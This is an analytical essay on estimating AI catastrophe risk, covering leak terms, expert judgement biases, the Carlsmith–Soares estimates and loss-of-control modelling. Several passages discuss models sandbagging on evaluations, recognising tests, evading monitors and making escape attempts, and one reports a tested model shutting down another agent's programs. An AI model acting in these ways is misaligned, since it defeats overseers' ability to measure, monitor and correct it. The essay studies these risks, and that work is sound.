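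Sabotage is a more serious gap, and the most relevant one for AI, where much of the modelled risk comes from people who intend harm. The summary never uses the word, even in its section on whether the study included all accidents, which mentions earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. The team built its estimates from data on component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors, which can't show how often somebody will attack a plant. Specialists knew about the problem, because critics raised it and the Commission gave it a separate section in its replies, but someone who read only the summary would not have learned that sabotage was left out.

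The summary also put an American's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, in a table that listed motor vehicles at one in 4,000. Rasmussen's team correctly labelled the reactor figure as a risk from accidents, but a reader comparing the two figures could easily mistake it for the whole risk of living near a reactor.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the Rasmussen study at length, and a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the study's error ranges were much too narrow. In 1979 the Commission announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. With about 50 plants running, Rasmussen's figure had implied roughly a 1% chance of any core melt in the three and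 a half years between the report and the accident.

One event can't show how wrong the estimate was, and it doesn't show that a missing scenario was to blame. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility because Rasmussen's team had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. Engineers found the list of accidents more useful than the overall estimate, and the same may prove true of the first AI risk models.

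### Giving the missing routes a number

In a Bayesian network, which links events by their probabilities, the equivalent of the "other" row is the leak term. If an attacker can succeed through any of several independent routes with probabilities pⱼ, and the leak is L, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − L) × Πⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

With two routes at 2% and 3% and no leak, the probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. Adding a 5% leak without changing the two routes almost doubles the probability to 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 9.7%.

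| Leak | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 24.0% |

A leak matters most when the modelled risk is small. If the listed routes gave a 60% risk, a 5% leak would raise the total only to 62%. Long chains of steps are especially sensitive to leaks because they produce small probabilities. Five necessary steps at 50% each give a 3.1% risk, but a 5% chance of a shortcut that avoids them raises this to about 8%.

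Murray and colleagues describe the SaferAI methodology as designed to map an AI model's possible risk scenarios exhaustively. They suggest that developers could use the results as evidence that they have identified and estimated all key hazards. Yet they set the leak term, which represents risk from causes outside the model, to zero, while acknowledging in two footnotes that it matters. The footnotes are a much more accurate description of the nine cyber models than the claim of exhaustive mapping. Omitting the term is understandable in early work, since nobody knows how to estimate it, but setting it to zero almost certainly understates the risk.

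A model of uplift needs two leak values, one for the baseline and one for the world with AI. Suppose AI doubles the probabilities of the two routes above to 4% and 6%. Without a leak, the total probability rises from 4.9% to 9.8%, an increase of 4.8 percentage points. If AI also doubles the leak from 5% to 10%, the total rises from 9.7% to 18.8%, an increase of 9.1 points. An analyst who used the same 5% leak in both cases would report an increase of only 4.6 points, because they would be assuming that AI gives no help with anything outside the model.

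There are several ways to estimate a leak value, none of them very good. One applies to incident records a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen before by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 200 AI incidents include 12 types that have each occurred once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 6%. But new types of incident could account for much more or less than 6% of the total harm. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that people report incidents voluntarily, so databases tend to contain the ones that attract attention.

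A second method compares the model with a separate estimate of the overall probability. If a panel of forecasters puts the probability of any successful attack at 8%, and the listed routes give 4.9%, the implied leak is 3.2%. This works only if the panel and the modellers agree about the listed routes. Otherwise, subtracting one group's estimate from another's can give a negative probability, as the epidemic forecasts show.

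It may be easier to start from the probability a regulator will accept. If the limit is 10%, the attack above stays within it as long as the leak is below 5.3%. Experts then only have to judge whether all the missing routes together are likelier than 5.3%. If nobody is willing to argue that the leak is below that figure, the model isn't enough to show that the attack is within the limit. Insurance regulators have a rougher remedy, requiring extra capital for risks that a firm's model misses.

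### How people judge what a list leaves out

All of these methods depend partly on human judgement, and psychologists have tested how well people allow for missing causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated each branch's share of failures. Two other groups saw diagrams that each left out a different three of the six named branches.

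People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" 7.8%. The two groups with shorter diagrams should have added the share of the missing branches to that category, raising it to 46.8% in one group and 61.1% in the other, but they gave it only 14.0% and 22.7%. They moved just 16% and 28% of the missing probability into "all other problems" and spread the rest over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

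Some of this may be less alarming than it looks. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the remaining branches. Someone who sees no branch for the battery might reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system, in which case they have put the cause under another heading rather than forgotten it. Narrow AI scenarios leave little room for such redefinition. An expert estimating ransomware attacks through a web application can't include attacks through a bribed employee without answering a different question.

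The car experiment also had a fixed total, because the students were dividing up failures that had already happened. The probability they took from missing causes went to other causes. A risk model that adds up scenarios leaves the risk from a missing cause out of its total. The experiment is good evidence that people underestimate an "other" category, but it can't give a correction factor for AI risk models.

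SaferAI could run a similar test on its own reviewers. Murray and colleagues sent an expert a scenario with 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three, which shows that one reviewer could spot wrong numbers. Removing three steps or routes instead would test whether reviewers also notice omissions.

Listing more causes can create the opposite error. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this effect unpacking and made it central to their 1994 paper *Support Theory*. Students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, judging accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes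 separately raised the total from 32% to 53%.

Over 90% of American deaths at the time were natural, so unpacking improved the students' estimate of natural deaths and worsened their estimate of unnatural ones. The added detail reminded them of real causes in both cases, but they were already overestimating unnatural deaths. An analyst who splits AI-enabled fraud into ten varieties and asks experts about each may likewise get a total that is too high, even if the varieties don't overlap.

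Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) showed that people tend to start by dividing probability evenly among the categories they are shown, and then adjust too little. The number of rows in a table can therefore influence their estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into unusual examples can lower its estimated probability, so adding a few exotic attacks to the description of "other" might make experts judge it less likely.

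### When the argument itself is wrong

A leak term covers routes missing from an otherwise sound model. But the model itself may rest on a bad theory, a wrong simplification or a programming mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers this problem in light of fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world.

They begin with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

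P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

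More than one in a thousand such arguments are probably flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Rasmussen's team also made an error in their draft, which used a wrong figure for how quickly radioactive caesium weathers away. Correcting it was the main reason the average number of predicted cancer deaths rose about sevenfold.

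This argument undermines some estimates of very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such claims, applies it to a physicist's talk that mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper treats the chance that an estimate is wrong as far greater than the tiny probability it gives, and a more precise calculation can't change that.

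Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could also mean the true risk is lower than reported, but a reported risk of one in a billion can fall only slightly and could rise a great deal. Correcting for possible mistakes hardly changes moderate probabilities. In their example, it might turn 10% into 10.001%. The correction therefore has little effect on an estimate that ransomware will cost billions next year, though a bad model could still get the amount badly wrong.

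The possibility that a safety argument is flawed matters much more when a developer claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model causes a disaster at one in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is about one in 2,000, roughly 50 times the developer's estimate. If the developer had a second, independent argument that was equally reliable, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25%, and the overall chance of disaster would fall to about one in 29,000.

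That improvement depends on real independence. Two teams that start from the same list of threats can both miss the same one, and AI companies, independent modellers and lawmakers have borrowed from one another's lists. The 1% is the hardest number to justify, since it has to come from what people would believe about the risk without the argument. Nuclear engineers could at least look at accidents in other industries, but people who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The formula doesn't resolve that disagreement, but a developer who uses it can't treat a very small number as if the argument behind it were certain.

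### Asking for the bottom line

A detailed model can miss so much that perhaps analysts should ask experts for the final answer directly. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in a 2026 response to SaferAI's summary of its cyber models on LessWrong, an online forum. Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI.

Roger would describe a new AI model's abilities to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage they expect in a year, mainly because a few considerations could each change the answer enormously, and experts can take them into account without fitting them into a diagram. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, criminals will use it much more. As losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. Governments may step in. AI may also help defenders find flaws in their own software first, although they may be slow to install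 the fixes.

SaferAI's models leave out most of this because they treat their parameters as independent and hold defences constant. Getting the probability of each attack step right won't help much if the number of attacks is wrong by a factor of ten. Roger favoured asking experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit calculations where useful, and collecting better data on narrow questions. He objected to using a fixed formula to turn those data into the final estimate.

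Krys had two good reasons for asking narrow questions. Experts in SaferAI's workshops found them easier to answer, and the answers show where the risk comes from, which helps a company decide what to fix. Krys also cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates, but acknowledged that they might not apply here. The most important objection to Roger's proposal was that experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, so with a broad one they could be picturing entirely different attacks without anyone noticing.

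Averaging experts' estimates could produce a wrong answer even when the experts agree. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a major attack at 4%, but one is thinking only of criminals and the other only of hostile states. If each is right about the attackers they have in mind, and the two risks are independent, the true probability is 7.8%. Averaging their answers gives 4%, and because the answers match, there is no sign that each expert left something out.

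Roger had the opposite worry about narrow questions. Krys had argued that small steps help because experts agree on them more easily. Roger replied that if experts agree on every step but not on the overall risk, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the modeller has made that choice for them. The published range will then reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model's structure.

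Roger has the better argument about accuracy, at least while the models leave out how attackers and defenders react to each other. Krys conceded that the models' static nature was probably their biggest drawback, and doubted only that broad questions would do better. The fault-tree experiments give some reason for that doubt. Experts answering a broad question can consider anything relevant, but they may not think of it. In the experiments, even mechanics with years of experience failed to allow for faults that the diagram didn't show. Krys has the better argument about usefulness, because a single figure for annual damage doesn't help a defender decide where to start.

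SaferAI would like to use both methods and check the detailed models against experts' overall estimates, but Krys said that it had not yet had the time or money. Experts should give their overall estimate, and write down which attacks they had in mind, before they see the nine scenarios, because afterwards they will probably think mainly about those nine. They could then divide the estimate among the nine scenarios and "none of these". The share given to "none of these" would provide a first value for the leak term, and the written lists would show which attacks to model next.

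## Loss-of-control pathways that resist quantification

Experts who set aside a share of cyber losses for attacks that fit none of the listed scenarios can base their guess on decades of ordinary attacks. Loss of control has no comparable record, so it is hard to include in a total and can easily be left out.

SaferAI originally expected its quantitative method to work for loss of control. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues said that they had taken the characteristics of this risk into account. In 2026, however, Krys wrote on LessWrong that SaferAI was pursuing a "very different approach" to loss of control that was more qualitative. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), which Krys co-wrote, concludes that every stage of the quantitative method breaks down in this domain.

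### What the misuse formula lacks

Risk models for misuse start with what criminals do without AI. For loss of control that baseline is zero, so calculating an uplift factor would mean dividing by zero. Analysts can compare a new AI model with its predecessor instead, but then they need an absolute estimate for the predecessor.

It is also unclear what to count in place of attackers. Suppose a developer runs one model in a billion sessions a year, each session has an independent one-in-100-billion chance of starting a serious attempt to escape control, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then about 1%, and the chance of a successful one is about one in 100,000.

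Now suppose there is a 1% chance that training gave the model a hidden aim, which leads to an attempt in one session in a million. The chance of any attempt is still about 1%. But if the aim exists, there will be about 1,000 attempts. Unless early failures alert somebody, the overall chance that at least one succeeds is then about 0.6%, roughly 600 times the first figure. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth because every session runs the same model, but it depends on the 1%, which nobody knows how to measure.

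Carlucci and colleagues count no catastrophic precedents. There have been smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, and analysts in other fields extrapolate from small events to large ones. Seismologists can do this because they have recorded earthquakes of many sizes and know how much rarer the larger ones are. But nobody knows whether an AI system that breaks out of a test environment is a small version of a catastrophe or a different kind of event.

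Analysts also have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for splitting loss of control into steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to "Vingean uncertainty", named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did, but a spectator who couldn't predict its moves could be confident that it would beat an ordinary player. Similarly, a forecaster might be more confident about who would win a contest between people and a far more capable AI than about how they would win. This is a problem for methods that calculate the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of the steps leading to it.

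Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes its example of a sudden loss of control from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones. Chin acknowledges that readers may find the exact pathway unrealistic and notes that debates about such scenarios produce few concrete risk models.

Loss of control is also harder to test for than cyber misuse. A cyber evaluation measures whether a model can do a task, and the attacker supplies the motive. For loss of control, analysts also need to know how often a model would undermine its developers' control without being asked to, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls its propensity. Because models can recognise tests, a developer may learn little about a model's behaviour after release, even from a thousand test runs in which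 it behaves well.

Finally, analysts disagree about what they are estimating. A former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that loss of control tends to be "quite slippery" as a concept. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI is disruptive enough. So even a good estimate of the risk from misalignment would leave part of loss of control unmodelled.

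### Does the omission make AI look safer?

The argument that leaving out misalignment makes AI look safer than it is has four premises:

1. A total adds up terms that are never negative.
2. The omitted pathway carries a material risk.
3. People who use the total treat it as complete.
4. Nothing else in the model makes up for the omission.

Probabilities and death tolls can't be negative, so removing a row from a table of absolute risks can only lower the sum. But developers often compare a model with the one it replaces, and changes in risk can be negative, so removing a row can also raise the sum. Suppose a new model raises the annual risk from misuse from 0.5% to 0.6%, but is better aligned than the old one, so the risk from misalignment falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. A developer that counted only misuse would report an increase of 0.1 percentage points, even though the total fell by 0.1 points.

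How large an omitted risk must be to matter depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1% chance per year of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a million people, and a careful model of misuse gives 0.6%. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the omitted pathway should change the decision if it adds more than 0.4%. Adding 0.1% would leave the total within the limit at 0.7%, but adding 0.5% would raise it to 1.1%.

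Experts don't agree on which side of such a line the risk falls. The Singapore Consensus repeated the finding of the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that experts had reached no consensus on how likely loss of control was. They broadly agreed that the AI of early 2025 wasn't capable of causing it, but this is less reassuring now because models have become far more capable.

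The disagreement continued in 2026. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, includes researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI will probably end in loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. However, attendees at one recent summit of AI safety specialists leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, a preference that came mainly from those who expected human-level AI to take longer. They were still debating how well alignment was going. None of this shows that the omitted risk is above 0.4%, but it gives a developer no grounds for treating that risk as zero.

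A regulator who compares a misuse total of 0.6% with a 1% threshold and approves the release has treated the missing risk as smaller than 0.4%, whatever they privately believe about it. Careful readers won't mistake the misuse total for the whole risk, since the modelers say what it covers, but they may still underestimate what it leaves out. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw a shortened list allowed for only a fraction of what was missing, and AI experts may well do the same.

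The last premise fails if the risk model overestimates other risks. If the true misuse risk is 0.3% and the analyst cautiously reported 0.6%, the omitted risk can reach 0.7% before the decision changes. But the analyst chose that margin for uncertainty about viruses or hackers, so it will be the right size for misalignment only by luck. A leak term or a stricter limit could cover the omitted risk more reliably if someone chose it with misalignment in mind. A developer can also assess alignment separately and refuse to release an AI model that fails, or argue that its safeguards have closed the pathway.

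The argument therefore holds when someone compares an absolute risk total with a limit, as long as the missing risk exceeds the gap between the total and the limit and no separate check would catch it. It is much weaker when developers use misuse models to rank kinds of cyberattack, because leaving out misalignment doesn't directly affect that ranking.

### Hidden ability lowers the other estimates

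Misalignment can also distort the estimates that are in the table. If a model sandbagged on SaferAI's two benchmarks, all nine cyber estimates would be too low, even though they all concern human attackers.

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a model adds a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe. If the tests understate what the model can do, the true figure is 2%, and there is a 10% chance that they do. Then

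risk = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

This is nearly three times the reported risk, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the unlikely case. To show that the true figure is less than twice the reported one, the developer would need good evidence that the chance of understatement is below about 5%.

The same correction can reverse the regulator's decision even if no new pathway is added. If the risk from misuse is 0.6% when the tests are right and 5% when they understate the model's ability, a 10% chance of understatement raises the expected risk to 1.04%, just over the limit.

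Adding more scenarios doesn't reduce this error. An analyst with ten separate estimates can hope that some are too high and others too low, but a model that hides its ability pushes them all in the same direction. Ordinary mistakes, such as testing a model with poor tools or too little time, can have the same effect, so the calculation applies even if the model has no hidden aims.

A model that deliberately underperforms for testers might also underperform for criminals, in which case it would be no use to them and the low estimate of misuse risk would be right. The misuse risk is higher than the tests suggest only if attackers can use the ability that testers missed. They could if they retrain a model whose weights they can download, or if the model holds back only when it recognises a test. This argument doesn't apply to harm that the model causes on its own initiative, because the model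 can still use the ability it hid.

### Multiplying six premises

Joe Carlsmith published one of the best-known estimates of the missing risk in 2021, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He split the route to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

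Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his own quick probability estimates for the same six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
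| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision, and his low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. The estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so small changes to each one compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of his original figures (and capping the last at 100%) raises the result to almost 13%.

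Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He argued that someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will choose something near 50% for each step, which gives about 1.6% for six steps but 12.5% for three. The number of steps can therefore determine the result, regardless of the facts about AI. He also argued that the later probabilities should be much closer to 100% than people expect, because if the first few premises have come true, there is probably some underlying cause that makes the rest likely too.

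Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require several separate things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Multiplying their probabilities is correct in such cases. The skill is in splitting an argument where its real uncertainties lie. He had also written a version with three premises, which also gives about 5%. This is only a weak defence, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions.

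A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, without finding it attractive. Carlsmith accepted that his estimate was a lower bound for this reason, though he didn't think such cases made up most of the risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for starting with a list of what must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, since one can equally list what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. People who are cautious about every item will be optimistic if they use the first list and pessimistic if they use the second.

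Soares seems right that the format pulls estimates down, but it can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Both answered the same six questions, yet Carlsmith reached 5% and Soares 69%. They differ most on how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a disaster from growing.

### Running simulations

Other analysts have tried to apply Monte Carlo methods to loss of control. A "bowtie" analysis posted in June 2026 lists six threats, such as power-seeking and the weaponisation of AI, and two or three barriers against each. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds up the six results. This gives a 12.8% chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

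That interval is far too narrow for a subject on which informed people differ by a factor of ten or more. It comes from drawing 23 uncertain inputs independently, so high and low draws largely cancel out. But the same barrier, "scalable alignment techniques", appears in three of the six pathways, so an error in judging it would affect all three. The central figure also depends on how many barriers the analyst listed, which is a version of Soares's objection. Adding one more barrier to each pathway, with a 50% chance of failure, would halve the estimate to about 6%.

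A simulation that another analyst built for an AI safety course gave each model a score D for dangerous capabilities and a score R for protective measures. It turned the difference into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

Here T is the point at which risk begins to rise quickly, and k sets how steeply it rises. The median risk was about one in 60 million for the AI of the time, and 14.5% when the analyst assumed more dangerous capabilities and the same protection.

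The first figure is tiny mostly because of the shape of the curve. If D − R − T is −1, a steepness of 10 gives a risk of one in 22,000, and a steepness of 20 gives one in 485 million. No observation of AI systems can currently show which steepness is correct. The analyst acknowledged choosing many of the inputs personally and offered the model as an illustration, but someone who saw a figure like one in 60 million without that explanation could easily feel reassured.

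The longer-term estimates can at least be compared with the regulator's break-even point of 0.4% a year. The table converts each estimate into a constant annual risk, first assuming the risk is spread over the whole period to 2070, then assuming it all falls within ten years.

| Estimate | By 2070 | Annual risk, spread evenly | Annual risk, within one decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
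| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | More than 0.2% | More than 1.0% |
| Bowtie analysis, 2026 | 12.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Soares, three-premise version | 77% | 3.0% | 13.7% |

Only Soares's estimate clearly exceeds 0.4% if the risk is spread evenly, but all four estimates do if it falls within one decade, including the 5% that Carlsmith later abandoned as too low. An even spread is hard to defend, because the danger depends on very capable systems and AI has advanced much faster than most people expected in 2021. So a regulator who thought Carlsmith's original figure was about right could still be wrong to leave the risk out.

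These estimates cover different outcomes. The bowtie figure is for loss of control, which other barriers contain in most cases in the bowtie model. Carlsmith and Soares estimated permanent disempowerment, so their figures would be higher if they included lesser disasters. The probabilities of Carlsmith's first four premises multiply to 13.5%, his implied chance of misaligned AI causing over $1 trillion of damage.

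### A score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, took a more empirical approach in November. They gave 13 AI models 29 sets of tests and combined the results into three scores between 0 and 1:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

Huang and colleagues multiply motive, capability and evasion because they think loss of control requires all three at once. Motive covers tendencies such as self-preservation and power-seeking; capability covers autonomy, hacking and knowledge of weapons; and evasion covers behaviour such as deception, sandbagging and sabotage.

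They then tested whether the score predicts failures in longer simulations. They wrote 400 cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful objective and a monitor, an older OpenAI model that read the full record afterwards, didn't detect it. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to process data on a server that was short of memory, and it shut down another agent's programs to make room.

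The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 and correlated strongly with the models' average failure rates (0.84), although with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues tried to predict failures in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation.

Some of the detailed results are more useful than the total. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes recognising when they are being watched, but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which has similar ability, so capability alone didn't determine the risk. In three Alibaba models, letting the model reason before answering raised the motive score by 18% to 33%. The models tested are now about a year old, and newer ones show more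 signs of knowing when they are being tested.

A score of 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of catastrophe, and Huang and colleagues don't claim it does. To convert a score into a probability, an analyst would need to know how often models with that score have caused real disasters, and there are no cases to count. Even the simulated failure rates need careful interpretation, because some of the published scenarios push the model towards bad behaviour. In one, the model is instructed to hide a copy of some attack code before deleting the original. A model that does so has shown that it will obey a harmful instruction, which is worrying but is only weak evidence of what it would do without one.

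Because the score is a product, a model with no misaligned motive scores zero, even though people could still gradually lose control to a well-meaning system. The score can help a developer decide which of two models needs closer monitoring, but it can't supply the number missing from the regulator's total. Huang and colleagues used the score to choose training data and monitor instructions that cut one model's failure rate from 32% to 22%.

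### Finding failures without estimating them

Some safety engineers study how control works instead of trying to estimate a probability. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other safety-critical industries, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and look for commands that would be dangerous if missing, wrong or late. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these failures.

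*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI and tries it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The method can reveal accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The tested version covers only a simple control structure, without multiple AI agents or self-improving systems. Barrett and colleagues don't try to address alignment, and they leave open whether the framework would apply to AI at or above human level.

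Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, then applied STPA and two related methods to it. They found that the documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. A shutdown command could also come too late, because monitors review an agent's work with a delay. Neither finding proves that a real company has these problems, since companies may have arrangements they don't publish.

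Their most important finding for risk models is that safeguards can weaken together. As a company uses more AI-written code, managers grant more exceptions, reviewers have less time for each change and staff switch off alarms that never seem to catch anything. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one action in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same pressures raise every miss rate to 30%, 81 in 10,000 do. A risk model that assumed fixed miss rates would overlook this 81-fold increase, which occurs even though each safeguard still catches 70% of dangerous actions.

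This finding came from one of the three methods, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an AI agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate that assumption. The method therefore works best for gradual, unintended loss of control and worst for the strategic misalignment that worries Soares.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed warning signs of an attack without having to calculate its probability. A developer could use similar signs of loss of control to decide when to act, provided they appear early enough and the model doesn't hide them.

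### A guess or a stated gap

If the available numbers are this poor, perhaps analysts should leave the row blank and say so. Carlucci and colleagues take that view of their own results, declining even to rank the hazards they found because likelihoods based on public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". The bowtie analysis could give that impression, because its interval looks more certain than most of the published opinion that went into it. A policymaker might reasonably think the simulation had added evidence.

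Carlsmith offered his figures because he thought rough numbers were better than phrases like "significant risk" and helped people find out where they disagree. His exchange with Soares supports this by showing that much of their dispute is about the difficulty of alignment, which would have been hidden if both had only called the risk "serious". Murray and colleagues add that a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. Numbers are easier to test, but this advantage is smaller for loss of control, where an estimate of 5% by 2070 can't be checked against anything in the meantime.

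Stating that a risk has not been quantified is more honest than making up a number, but it helps only if someone has to respond to the omission. Any decision based on a numerical limit implicitly assigns the missing risk a value, even if nobody writes one down. A developer can write "loss of control not modelled" under a total of 0.6% and release the model exactly as if the risk of losing control were zero.

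The break-even point avoids some of this difficulty because it is calculated from the limit and the misuse estimate, with no guess about misalignment. The person approving the release would have to state that the omitted risk is below 0.4% a year, and give reasons. Narrower measurements could support or undermine those reasons. The Singapore Consensus, for example, mentions an attempt by a group at MIT to quantify how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. When serious estimates of the omitted risk fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they do in the table, the misuse total doesn't settle the decision, even if the misuse model is made more precise.

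## Exclusions with reasons and exclusions without them

People who argue that an unmodelled risk is small enough to accept usually say that the AI model can't cause the harm, that it wouldn't, or that it would add little to an existing risk. Each argument can be good, but each needs different evidence, and progress in AI can undermine all three.

### Cannot, would not, adds little

To show that a model can't do something, testers have to try hard to make it succeed. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggested that the model might manage many software tasks that take an hour if it had expensive enough support, such as software that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR still accepted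 Anthropic's claim, because even this level of ability would fall far short of what serious sabotage requires.

Exclusions based on what attackers can't do tend to become outdated quickly. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find and work out how to exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. SaferAI's reason for excluding hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure therefore no longer holds for any hobbyist who can use a model like Astra for such an attack, so the exclusion now depends on OpenAI's safeguards preventing that use.

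A model may also be unable to do harm because it lacks access, however skilled it is. For example, it can't corrupt code if it has no permission to edit it. This reason for excluding a scenario stops applying when the company grants that access, which can happen without any change to the model and without anyone rerunning a test.

To show that a model wouldn't do something, testers need to observe it in many situations, including ones where the harmful choice is easy and tempting. Even then, rare behaviour is very hard to rule out. In one small test, Anthropic gave Opus 4 documents that appeared to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios run ten times each. If the 110 runs were independent, the result would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to 2.7% at 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, there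 would be only 11 independent observations, and the limit would rise to 24%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent runs without a leak.

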